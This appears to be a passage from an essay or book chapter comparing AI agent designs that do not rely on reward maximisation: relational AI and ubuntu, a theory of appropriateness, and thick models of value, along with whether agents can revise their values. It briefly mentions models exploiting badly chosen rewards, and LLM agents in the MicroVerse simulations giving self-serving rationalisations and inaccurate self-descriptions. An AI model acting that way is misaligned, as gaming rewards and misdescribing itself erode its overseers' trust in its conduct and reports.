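In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) objects to treating AI mainly as rational decision making. She argues that rational reasoning doesn't always show the right way to proceed, because what is right depends on the situation. She wants a relational approach that draws on feminist and non-Western philosophy, especially *ubuntu*.

Dignum thinks of an AI system as a combination of technology and people, and she doesn't propose a new way for a program to choose. She compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, because the pie depends on the cook and the apples as much as on the instructions. So she would trace the deletion of Ana's father's file to the people who built the program, bought it and let it run alone overnight. She insists that ethical AI should leave people with more responsibility for what their systems do.

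In a related proposal from 2020, Sabelo Mhlambi argued that the Western tradition behind AI treats rationality as the mark of a person. He considered *ubuntu*, the view that people are persons through other people, a better basis for governing AI. People who followed it would ask how a system affects relationships and communities, including communities that had no part in designing it.

Both proposals are about how people should build and govern AI, and neither requires the AI itself to have relationships. A hospital could accept both and still use a reward-maximising robot to deliver medicine, as long as it consulted the people affected and took responsibility for the results.

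### Agents that do what is appropriate

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe an agent that chooses its actions without any reward. They take its method from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who thought that people often decide by working out what is appropriate for someone like them. The agent works like this:

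1. It receives a description of what has just happened and retrieves relevant memories.
2. A language model answers two questions from this material: "What kind of situation is this?" and "What kind of person am I?"
3. The model then answers a third question, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"
4. The agent does whatever the answer says and stores the episode in its memory.

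In their example, an agent called Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memories say that she is hungry and likes apples, so the language model predicts that Alice will eat the apple, and she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need a memory telling her not to eat it, because the model has learned that people don't eat plates.

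Leibo and colleagues think this largely solves the frame problem, which de Sousa thought emotions solved for people. Researchers once worried about how to write a reward that would make a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. A language model can already infer that somebody probably wants the phone back, so one can just tell the robot to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues are right about many everyday cases, but companies usually also train their models with rewards, and a model can learn to exploit a badly chosen reward even if it can correctly predict what a janitor would do.

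Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) have since extended their theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, arguing that rational choice is itself a norm. When people list their options, predict the consequences and pick the option with the highest expected value, they are doing what their community has taught them to do in such situations. For example, a journal may reject an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility, and a manager may get into trouble for a decision she can't support with a cost-benefit analysis.

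They contrast this with bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. The bows work well, and hunters use them to get most of the meat in their diet. Yet researchers found that expert makers didn't know some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and often explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. An economist could describe each bow as the solution to an optimisation problem, even though the maker hadn't solved one.

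Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can explain everything rational choice theory explains, and more simply, because nobody has to supply a utility function from outside. The agent's preferences can develop from its experiences and culture. This is attractive, but the claim to simplicity is hard to accept because their agent relies on a language model, which is far more complicated than a utility function. Someone also has to write "Alice likes to eat apples" in the example, just as someone has to choose the numbers in a utility function, though in a longer simulation the agent could acquire such memories itself.

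Like an unrestricted utility function, the theory can fit any choice after the fact. If Ana takes the post, we can say she is an ambitious person and that ambitious people take such posts. If she stays, we can say she is a devoted daughter. Here too, we should decide how to describe Ana before we see her choice.

This design replaces maximisation as the agent's way of choosing. Developers have built these agents and run them in simulated communities. But as an explanation of human behaviour, the theory rests mostly on earlier research on people, such as experiments in which a minority of about 25 per cent changed a whole group's convention.

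### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value". Two of them also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and the two papers make similar objections to preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises a common alternative, writing values down as plain text. Suppose a company tells its assistant to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether the assistant should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas, because each could count as helpful.

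Edelman and colleagues want designers to take a position on what sort of thing a value is, without deciding which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about. For example, a designer might say that a value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Under that rule, being a good nurse could count as a value, but earning more money could not.

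The best-tested example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. They asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, whereas a survey of preferences would probably have split people into two camps. Some people first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of the Bible, then said they would consider whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph and used it to identify the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were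 fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

That is an impressive level of agreement on such a subject. It shows that people accepted the procedure, but not that an assistant following the winning values would give better advice. The method only identifies values, so engineers would still have to get a model to act on them, perhaps by scoring its answers against those values and training it to score highly. The judgements about wisdom are also comparisons between two options, much like the ones raters make. So the method mainly changes what people compare and what a system could be trained to pursue, and it is compatible with maximisation.

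Other thick models would change how an agent decides. Edelman and colleagues discuss agents that consider what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. In our prisoner's dilemma, such an agent would compare the 3 everyone gets if everyone cooperates with the 1 everyone gets if everyone defects, and so cooperate. It could do this without putting any weight on the other player's payoff, whereas Srinivasa and Deshmukh's agent would need a weight of more than 2/3 to be sure of cooperating. It still uses payoffs, but it doesn't choose whichever move is best for itself given what the other player does.

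Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their plans include agents that negotiate on people's behalf and assistants that help people clarify what they value. Such an assistant might ask someone who wants to be healthier whether she cares about living longer or about enjoying physical activity.

### Can these agents revise what they care about?

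Ana can ask whether money deserves so much weight in her life, and change her mind for a reason. The designs differ a good deal in whether they allow an agent to do anything similar:

| Design | What the agent can revise | Standard for revising it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention | Its beliefs, plans and commitments | Whether they still serve the goals it has |
| Homeostatic learning | Its estimates of what will meet its needs | Distance from a fixed set point |
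| Sense of self | Its choices, but not whom it cares about | Weighted payoffs |
| Appropriateness | Its view of itself and of what is appropriate | What the relevant community approves of |
| Thick models | Its values, if someone builds such an agent | Whether the new value improves on the old one |

An agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can abandon a plan to earn more money, but the basic design gives it no way to question whether it should want the money. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could have adjusted an animal's set points, in which case the animal doesn't choose them. Srinivasa and Deshmukh leave open how an agent should decide whom to identify with, and whether its concern for others should change with experience. In *An Identity Based Agent Model for Value Alignment* (2024), agents can identify with values as well as people, but what they identify with stays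 the same in every context.

Agents that run on language models can rewrite their descriptions of themselves. *MicroVerse* (2026) reports nine simulations of 25 such agents that had to pay for water. A prompt asked the agents to compare their original self-descriptions with their current ones. They added 111 moral limits on what they would do, and 27 of these were about their own rationalisations or inaccurate self-descriptions, such as presenting inaction as a strategy. The prompt never mentioned self-deception, though the comparison may well have suggested it. An agent can also criticise itself a great deal without changing much in what it does. One agent, Hale, revised its identity five times in a single run without completing a trade.

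When an agent's behaviour changes, we still need a way to tell whether it has improved. Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for the theory of appropriateness. If Huck asks what a boy like him does when he meets an escaped slave, the answer his town has taught him is to turn Jim in. Leibo and colleagues can reply that people belong to several communities and that friends develop standards of their own, so Huck could also ask what a friend of Jim's would do. That is a plausible account of what happened on the raft, but it doesn't explain why Huck was right to act as Jim's friend rather than as a member of his town.

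According to Edelman and colleagues, one value may improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it. Ana might decide that her idea of a good daughter left out her own life, and replace it with a better one. If two values conflict, a broader one may explain when each should come first. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Edelman and colleagues also think that a society that stops accepting slavery has made progress, but that a list of its preferences before and after would show only that they had changed.

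But someone has to judge what counts as an omission. If Klingefjord's team had interviewed Huck's neighbours, most would probably have said that a boy becomes wiser by respecting other people's property. Edelman and colleagues mention a stricter standard, that a principle must be justifiable to everyone it affects. Jim could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to own him, so this standard would support what Huck did. To apply it, though, designers must first count Jim among the people who are owed a justification. An agent that had learned its values from Huck's town might leave him out.
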